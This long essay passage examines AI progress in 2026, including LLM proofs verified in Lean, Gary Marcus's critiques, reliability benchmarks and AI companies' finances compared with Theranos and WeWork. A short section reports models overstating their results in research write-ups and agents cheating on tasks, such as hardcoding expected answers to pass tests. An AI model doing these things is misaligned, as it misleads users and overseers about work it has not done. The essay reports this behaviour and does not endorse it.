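Most of the evidence that progress had continued came from benchmarks, but a model's training data may have included their questions or similar ones. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this weakness because nobody has written down the answers. In 2026 LLMs began to solve such problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, lists the milestones: a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, hundreds of results at once in October, and the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

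### How a model and Lean work together

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a model can write the numbers as 2k and 2m and state that their sum is 2(k + m). Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, accepts this step. If the model writes the sum as 2km instead, the kernel rejects it, and the model receives the error message as input for its next attempt.

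To prove a long theorem, the model first divides the proof into smaller statements. It can mark the unproved ones with the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept them for now, and then replace each "sorry" with a proof. Lean has small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps. Anthropic used a team of Claude agents in this way to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following Andrew Wiles's original proof. The agents worked from a plan that showed which statements depended on which and described each one in ordinary language, so that the agents could find and reuse them. They finished in just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens.

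A proof in Lean has to include steps that mathematicians leave out on paper. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example from a short proof that he had Claude write in Lean. The proof needs n^k × 2^−n to be less than 1. With k = 3, this holds from n = 10 upwards but fails at n = 9. On paper a mathematician ignores the short inputs, but the Lean proof has to deal with them separately.

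The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. People have to check that, usually by comparing the statement with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the points at which a function called the zeta function equals zero. It is equivalent to a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread:

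|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × log x

- π(x) is the number of primes up to x.
- Li(x) is an estimate of that number, the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x.
- C is a constant.

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000. This error is well within the limit of roughly a million, the square root of a trillion. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the error stays within such a limit however far one counts. In October OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of a much weaker limit, roughly x^(7/8) for the primes below x. For x = 10^24, this allows an error of about 10^21, compared with about 10^12 under the hypothesis.

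Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the full proof in a four-page note. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked on a simplified problem, and led Claude to the corresponding part of the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

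The argument builds on a proof of a related theorem. That proof uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

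He published the proof only as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed with two independent tools that it proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct.

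Much of the proof's length came from carelessness. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000. Volunteers who deleted unused parts of the Lean code could shorten it by only about 8%. Then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, rewrote it with colleagues and Claude. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a compact version with about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one with about 300,000 lines and a guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

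### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People played a much smaller part in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that all its conditions, such as "x or not-y or z", hold. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that no algorithm could do much better. Specifically, they proposed that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

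Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then helped to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI's internal model refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly:

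n × log log n / √(log n)

Ignoring a constant factor, the fraction that multiplies n is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100 variables. It shrinks towards zero, so the hypothesis is false, but it shrinks so slowly that the algorithm has no practical use. Within days two researchers had posted simpler proofs, so other people could understand this idea quickly. By contrast, three days after the Riemann announcement nobody could yet explain that whole proof.

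### Marcus's reply

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but thought people were drawing the wrong lessons from it. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. If AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. He also doubted that the proof was very useful or innovative, since it was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques.

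Marcus emphasized the tools most. Lean is a special-purpose symbolic system, and Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people wrote over many years. He expected Mathlib to be of little use in biology, business or robotics. Both tools depend on formal verification, which is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. He noted his 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

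He compared the proof to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that Deep Blue's win was also an amazing use of brute force, but that it was special-purpose and "didn't generalize to all that much else".

### How much the mathematician did

By his own account, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof and Claude took over later, which supports Marcus's view. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the proof without him. A model did solve another major problem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, without such guidance, though people had formulated the question.

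OpenAI's October release contains many more unaided results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release four days later:

- OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%.
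- By OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.
- A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of them.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.
- Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Marcus had objected the day after the release, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the procedure or the model's design. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or "just be a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". He was wrong about the failure rate, because Fortnow reported that same day, in *Open No More* (2026), that the model had solved under 10% of the problems. But he was right about the procedure, since Leech and colleagues found that only ten proofs came with the prompts used to produce them.

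The failure rate was above 90%, but on problems that specialists had been unable to solve. Chance cannot explain the successes. If a proof has 100 steps and only ten plausible options at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences. A model that finds a valid one within a few million tokens must be very good at choosing which steps to attempt, so "brute force" is a poor description.

The charge that the Riemann proof contained nothing new has also weakened. The page count was a joke, and Alpöge's note already described the chain of theta lifts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description suggests a new connection. Other mathematicians still have to judge how original it is and whether it leads to further results.

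Tao has been more concerned about how an abundance of proofs will affect mathematics. Before the October release, he warned that results could arrive faster than people can review and absorb them, as The Decoder reports. He expected mathematicians to still decide which results matter and how to present them. The day after the release, his blog carried the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) as a guest post. The statement accuses OpenAI of disregarding scientific norms and objects that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." These complaints about how companies treat a profession don't settle what the models can do.

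### Does Lean vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

A language model working with Lean is a neurosymbolic system, with Lean as the symbolic part. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, and that description is broad enough to include a proof checker. Marcus also wrote in 2022 that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form and that AI should use it. Lean's library, Mathlib, is an example of such knowledge.

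Lean's contribution is large. The Riemann code contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If a model had proved each of them with 99.99% reliability, and its errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.9999^819,000, or less than one in 10^35. LeCun's argument about compounding errors rests on the same arithmetic. The argument fails when a checker rejects each bad step, and here that checker was Lean, a symbolic program.

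Scott Aaronson offers further support in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 20 November, mathematicians and companies had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

The objection is that Marcus has relabelled formal verification as the symbolic AI he had called for. In 2020 he proposed systems that would reason with explicit models of the world, and in 2022 he argued that symbols handle complex reasoning more dependably than neural networks. In the 2026 proofs, a neural network chose the approach, invented the intermediate statements and wrote the steps, while Lean only checked whether the steps were valid.

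One case supports this objection, because Claude found the result before Lean certified it. Earlier in 2026, a non-mathematician asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude found a new result about where the zeros of the zeta function can lie. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the finding and recommended that a number theorist check it. Two mathematicians examined the work while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version.

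In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and he imagined combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. He hoped for a system that could fill in the details of his proofs and check them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves.

Marcus can claim that a symbolic tool made neural output trustworthy, which is a substantial part of what he wanted. The stronger claim, that reasoning of this quality needs a symbolic component to do the reasoning, has held up poorly. The companies have not published how much they used Lean in training, so the networks may have learned some of their skill from its feedback. That would help Marcus's case, but the skill would still be in the networks.

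### Outside mathematics

Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is weak as a description of the system. Deep Blue could only play chess, but according to Anthropic, the model that wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which the company sells for ordinary work. The comparison could still turn out to be right about how much practical difference the proofs make. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also made it after the Navier–Stokes result in September, but Scientific American explains that he meant a major change in how people think about machine intelligence.

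How far the ability generalises is a question for other kinds of evidence. METR measures it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
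- h is the model's time horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, h was nearly an hour, but the model reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies that b is about 1. The same curve gives 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds, although METR's data cannot establish such a high rate with any precision. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still fail often on much shorter tasks.

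METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If the time horizon followed the same pattern, its doubling time would fall from four months to two.

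All of these tasks have clear goals, and most have automatic scoring, so they do not address Marcus's point about verification. The programmer Simon Willison gives less formal but broader evidence in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). He dates the first big change to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model whose code was usually right without his corrections. He had a similar experience with OpenAI's models from that month. From June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, he could set a goal, provide tools and let the model work. He later gave Claude models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and Fable 5.2 located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

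Willison's third change is the most relevant to Marcus's argument. In September he still told audiences that designing an enjoyable game was a human skill. Claude Opus 5.5 then spent 12 hours playing and rebalancing a strategy game he had found boring, and he thought the result was deeply entertaining. No program can check whether a game is fun. But Willison is one enthusiastic user judging his own projects. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, is a stricter test. It grades software changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%.

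Chollet's ARC tests measure more directly how systems handle unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions and scores a system partly on how efficiently it acts compared with people.

| Test | Early scores | Scores in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
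| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

ARC Prize reported the early scores and verified Astra's, and Mowshowitz reported the score for Fable 5.2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, people could solve every game, while the games seemed almost impossible for LLMs. That gap closed in about eight months. Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't rule out training aimed at the format, because developers can practise on similar games. Astra's two scores also differ by nearly 30 points, which shows how much its performance depends on the software around it. This dependence limits its robustness.

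### Guessing, research and cheating

Models of the same generation often guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
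| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a false answer instead of declining. It is not the share of all answers that are false. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% would give false answers to about 18 of the other 30. A model that answers 40 correctly and has a rate of 11% would give fewer false answers, about seven, and decline the other 53.

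These figures are evidence against the leading models' reliability, but also against the idea that an LLM cannot tell when it lacks an answer, since Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer in nearly every case where it did not know. All these systems are LLMs, so the large differences between them probably come from how developers trained them and what behaviour they rewarded.

An October 2026 test by Epoch AI came closer to measuring whether mathematical ability carries over to science. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so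 their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Marcus would expect such a failure. A model can check a mathematical step almost immediately, while an experiment on training is slow, expensive and noisy, and choosing the right one takes judgement. But the test covered only one discovery, and people did not attempt it under the same conditions.

Models do better when someone else defines the task. OpenAI estimated in November that, without help, its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code to serve models to customers. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar divide in July. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

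Cheating is a different kind of unreliability. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and published these rates in December:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra had the lowest cheating rate here but the highest guessing rate in the table above, so a single reliability scale cannot describe it. People who rely on a model need to know which kind of failure matters for their task.

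### Whether uneven reliability is compatible with understanding

Cheating is weak evidence of a lack of understanding. An agent that writes the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests may understand the task and the tests very well. It is untrustworthy because it tries to pass the tests instead of doing what the user wanted. Wrong guesses about one subject are also compatible with understanding others. A physicist who bluffs about history still understands physics, though colleagues would be wise to check the physicist's claims.

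On ability-based accounts of understanding, a model that repeatedly proves new theorems understands a good deal of mathematics, and it would be strange to hold it to a stricter standard than the mathematicians who failed to prove them. Model-based accounts also require a coherent grasp of the subject, and the same proof could come from a large collection of loosely connected techniques instead. A finished proof doesn't show which of these produced it, because the Lean proof checker has filtered out the model's mistakes, so the model's failures within mathematics are more informative.

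A model's ability to work with a finished proof is better evidence of understanding. In October the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz tried to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and didn't explain why earlier impossibility results did not apply. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state clearly two properties the proof relied on, it pieced the statements together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

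Her account gives evidence both for and against understanding. A mathematician who understood the argument well would normally have explained it better, although training that rewards correct proofs gives a model little practice in explaining them. But producing the right statement on request takes more than copying a passage. Claude's part in reducing the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines is similar evidence, because deleting unused code had barely shortened it and the work required reorganising the argument. However, Anthropic has not separated Claude's contribution from that of Sernau and his colleagues.

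The models of late 2026 have robust understanding in some areas, to a degree that GPT-3's critics did not expect, but lack it in others that people find easier. Freeborn's term "fractured" understanding describes this combination better than comparing the models to stochastic parrots or human experts. A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve easier ones nearby, and employers and examiners rely on this. The same inference is much weaker for LLMs. For example, a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that it understands number theory, but we can infer little from it about whether the model will admit that it does not know a date.

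## 2023 to 2026: comparing AI companies to Theranos, WeWork and other failures

Critics often question the value of AI companies and the honesty of their executives by comparing the companies to famous business failures. Someone who compares OpenAI to WeWork means that investors overpaid for a real business, while someone who compares it to Theranos is suggesting fraud. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not answer the question of value or the question of honesty.

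### Four failed companies

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machine could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It could do only about a dozen, and the company secretly ran most of the others on ordinary laboratory equipment. Investors valued Theranos at $9 billion. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Holmes told them to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when the company took in little more than $100,000. In January 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

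WeWork took long leases on office buildings and rented out the space for short periods. Its main backer, SoftBank, valued it at $47 billion in January 2019. That August its prospectus showed that it had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, and had promised landlords $47 billion in future rent. Investors lost interest and WeWork cancelled its planned stock-market listing. Within weeks its value had dropped to about $8 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

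Enron, an energy company, hid debts in partnerships it controlled and exaggerated its profits. It went bankrupt in 2001, and courts convicted several of its executives. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, borrowed heavily to buy property loans and went bankrupt in 2008 after the loans lost value. The damage spread because many other firms had lent to Lehman or traded with it.

Three questions separate these cases.

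| | Did the product work? | Did leaders knowingly mislead investors? | Could revenue cover costs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theranos | No | Yes, according to a jury | No |
| WeWork | Yes | Its prospectus disclosed the losses | Not with the leases it had signed |
| Enron | Partly | Yes, according to the courts | Not after its hidden debts came to light |
| Lehman Brothers | Yes | Prosecutors charged no executives | Only while property prices held up |

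A company resembles Theranos if its product does not work and its leaders have lied about it, but it can resemble WeWork even if its product is excellent and everyone has told the truth. A comparison to Lehman also concerns how many other firms the company's failure would damage.

### Who compared whom

Marcus started with doubts about revenue. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), he noted rumours that the whole industry was earning only hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He accepted that this could grow a thousandfold but thought it unwise to assume it would. He expected programmers to keep paying, because they can find and fix a model's errors. But he did not think coding and cheap copywriting could support valuations such as OpenAI's, then $29 billion.

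In 2024 Gary Marcus wrote that OpenAI could come to be seen as "the WeWork of AI". He cited its operating losses, its low morale, the absence of GPT-5, and competitors that were catching up or giving away similar technology. Carrigan's *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?* quotes the passage and calls the comparison overstated, because OpenAI had a remarkable if flawed product, while WeWork had office space "masquerading as a disruptive innovation". Carrigan still takes the financial argument seriously.

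That autumn, an OpenAI employee published a graph of the company's progress that gave Marcus "major Theranos vibes". It had real dates on the horizontal axis but no label on the vertical axis. The curve showed a gap between GPT-4 and o1 three times as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and it extended into the future. Marcus knew of no measurement that would produce such a curve. He still preferred the comparison with WeWork. He had generally avoided mentioning Theranos because OpenAI releases products that customers can try, and he wrote that it was "hard to call that smoke and mirrors".

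Marcus was less restrained in June 2025, after Altman published an essay claiming that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Marcus wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked whether Holmes had done the same. He added a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Holmes. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Altman replied that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of happy users and ran the world's fifth-biggest website, and added, "we deliver, he keeps ordering us off his lawn". Marcus answered that he would praise OpenAI if Altman and others had not exaggerated what the technology could do.

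Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. The book is mostly about hype, although its title suggests deliberate deception. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies, and that exaggerated claims help companies sell products and justify replacing or underpaying workers. Their charge differs from the one that sent Holmes to prison, because a company can do all of this while keeping honest accounts.

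By June 2026 Marcus had turned to a less dramatic comparison, writing in the Financial Times that AI companies might come to resemble airlines, with small margins, intense competition, high expenses and a dependence on other firms' hardware. He also warned that governments might have to bail the companies out. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarises his article. The following month Zitron used Lehman Brothers as his comparison.

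### From understanding to share prices

The end of Marcus's 2023 essay connects his scientific criticism to his financial one. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs lack robust understanding, and scaling will not supply it.
2. They will therefore keep hallucinating.
3. Customers will not pay a trillion dollars a year for software that hallucinates.
4. Valuations that assume revenue on that scale are too high.

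In his February 2025 Fortune article, Marcus estimated that investors had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that scaling would lead to AGI. He reasoned that if this premise was false, the promise behind the valuations was false too.

But investors bought shares in companies, which can change their methods. OpenAI's shareholders have a stake in everything it sells, including reasoning models, which pure scaling did not produce. The failure of pure scaling would have ruined them only if OpenAI had found nothing else that worked.

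The step from hallucinations to revenue is also weak, because unreliable software can be worth buying. Suppose that a correct result is worth b to a customer, the model is right with probability p, it costs m to run and its work costs k to check. If the customer throws away the wrong answers, the average gain per task is:

gain = p × b − k − m

A high error rate matters less where checking is cheap. In an invented example, a model is right 70% of the time and costs $5 to run. On a programming task worth $100 that needs $10 of checking, the customer gains $55 on average. On legal research worth the same amount, where a lawyer has to spend $80 checking the output, the customer loses $15. Marcus made the same observation about programmers in 2023, but he underestimated how much they and their employers would spend. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Anthropic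 has cornered the corporate market with its coding tools. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than half of OpenAI's entire 2023 valuation.

The comparison with airlines does not depend on the first three steps. Airliners work very well, but many airlines have still lost their investors' money because competition passes most of the benefit to passengers.

The charge of fraud depends on what executives believed. An executive who sincerely expects scaling to produce AGI and turns out to be wrong has made a bad forecast, whereas Holmes misrepresented what her machine could already do and how much money her company was making.

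### Does the product work?

The comparison with Theranos fails on this question because patients had no easy way to tell whether a Theranos result was accurate, whereas anyone can give an LLM a task and look at the answer. Independent checkers have also confirmed LLMs' best mathematical results.

Customers' spending is further evidence. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents give a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million. A company that spends nine times as much on a product after using it for a year has presumably found a use for it, though some customers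 may be experimenting or worried about falling behind their competitors.

Whether a product works also depends on what its seller promised. Marcus told Fortune (2025) that GPT-5 "was sold, basically, as AGI, and it just isn't". OpenAI's announcement had claimed less, though Altman's talk of superintelligence encouraged people to expect more. Such exaggeration is common in the industry and deserves criticism, but it is much less serious than selling blood tests that give patients wrong results, as Theranos did.

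### Have executives misled investors?

The most serious recent dispute is about OpenAI's annualised revenue. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its figure for September was about $50 billion. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company had earlier indicated $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, Axios, 2026) describes the same gap.

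The higher figure would have required about $5.8 billion of revenue in September, more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the whole quarter. An error of that size matters to anyone deciding what to pay for shares. Landymore writes that people took it as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested. It would be evidence of fraud if someone at OpenAI gave investors the higher figure knowing it was false. The reports do not establish that, and OpenAI itself supplied the lower figure.

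Other complaints are about broken promises. Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", and OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. Marcus also noted that OpenAI never shipped the robots it had promised in a campaign featuring a Rubik's cube. Customers may reasonably trust the company less, but changing a business plan does not amount to deceiving investors.

In the posts where Marcus invokes Theranos and Holmes, he cites a graph and a series of promises, but no finding by a court or regulator that OpenAI defrauded its investors. Regulators have acted against false claims about AI in smaller cases. In March 2024 the SEC settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for making false statements about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

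Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, warns on its cover that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic's figures for 2026 are unaudited. But US law lets shareholders sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them, so Anthropic has a strong reason to be accurate. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks and from people who have seen its presentations to investors.

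Critics also compare AI companies to Enron because these companies and their suppliers invest in one another. Microsoft reportedly made much of its $10 billion investment in OpenAI as credits for its own cloud service. Zitron, quoted by Carrigan, compared this to an airline investing in a company by giving it air miles. In November 2025, after an online essay likened the chip maker Nvidia to Enron, Nvidia sent analysts a memo denying that it used separate entities to hide debt. Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier's money returns to it as sales, but they resemble Enron's conduct only if the companies conceal them.

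### Can revenue cover the costs?

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, using audited documents that the Financial Times had verified. This is probably compatible with TechSpot's $21 billion, which matches $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue. The larger figure presumably includes charges from outside ordinary operations.

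OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Including stock-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

Anthropic was much closer to covering its costs. In the same quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at higher prices than under its long contracts, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners,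 while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the first half, the net loss was $80.7 billion but the operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of the difference came from notes convertible into Anthropic's shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, but by the usual measure of operating profit it was slightly below break-even.

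These figures allow a direct comparison with WeWork. In the table, the AI companies' annual revenue is their third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| | WeWork, 2019 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $1.8 billion (2018) | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Growth over a year | 2.1 times | Almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 106% (net) | 135% (operating) | 3% (operating) |
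| Valuation | $47 billion | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.4 trillion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 26 | 31 | 21 |
| Future commitments or plans | $47 billion in rent | $750 billion for computing, through 2030 | $895 billion, mostly for computing |
| Commitments or plans divided by revenue | 26 | 19 | 13 |

Marcus's comparison of OpenAI to WeWork was reasonable, because relative to revenue, OpenAI's losses and valuation are similar to WeWork's or worse. The main difference is the cost of growth. WeWork had to rent more buildings to serve more tenants, and each building cost roughly as much as the last. AI companies also need more computers to serve more customers, but better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given task.

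OpenAI's spending on each dollar of revenue is falling. In the second quarter it spent $16.8 billion, not counting stock-based pay, to bring in $6.7 billion. In the third it spent $20.9 billion to bring in $10 billion. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 1.49 and costs by a factor of 1.24. If both rates continued, the time until revenue caught up with costs would be:

quarters to break even = ln(costs ÷ revenue) ÷ ln(revenue growth ÷ cost growth)

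With these figures, that is ln(2.09) ÷ ln(1.49 ÷ 1.24), or about four quarters. But OpenAI would then have to earn around $50 billion in the third quarter of 2027, and it forecasts only $105 billion for that year. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so it does not expect to cover its costs soon. The cash burn forecast for 2026 is about 80% higher than an earlier one, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

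Planned spending on computing makes the problem larger. OpenAI's $750 billion, spread evenly over the five years to 2030, would be $150 billion a year, more than four times the $35 billion of revenue it expects in 2026. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected a total cash shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, which lenders or investors will have to cover. Anthropic's commitments run for about two decades and would average about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its present annual revenue, though the payments will not be even.

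OpenAI will therefore need outside money for several more years, as WeWork did. Anthropic could probably cover the cost of the services it sells now, but its commitments still depend on much more growth. Slower growth or a price war would hurt both companies.

### Zitron and Lehman Brothers

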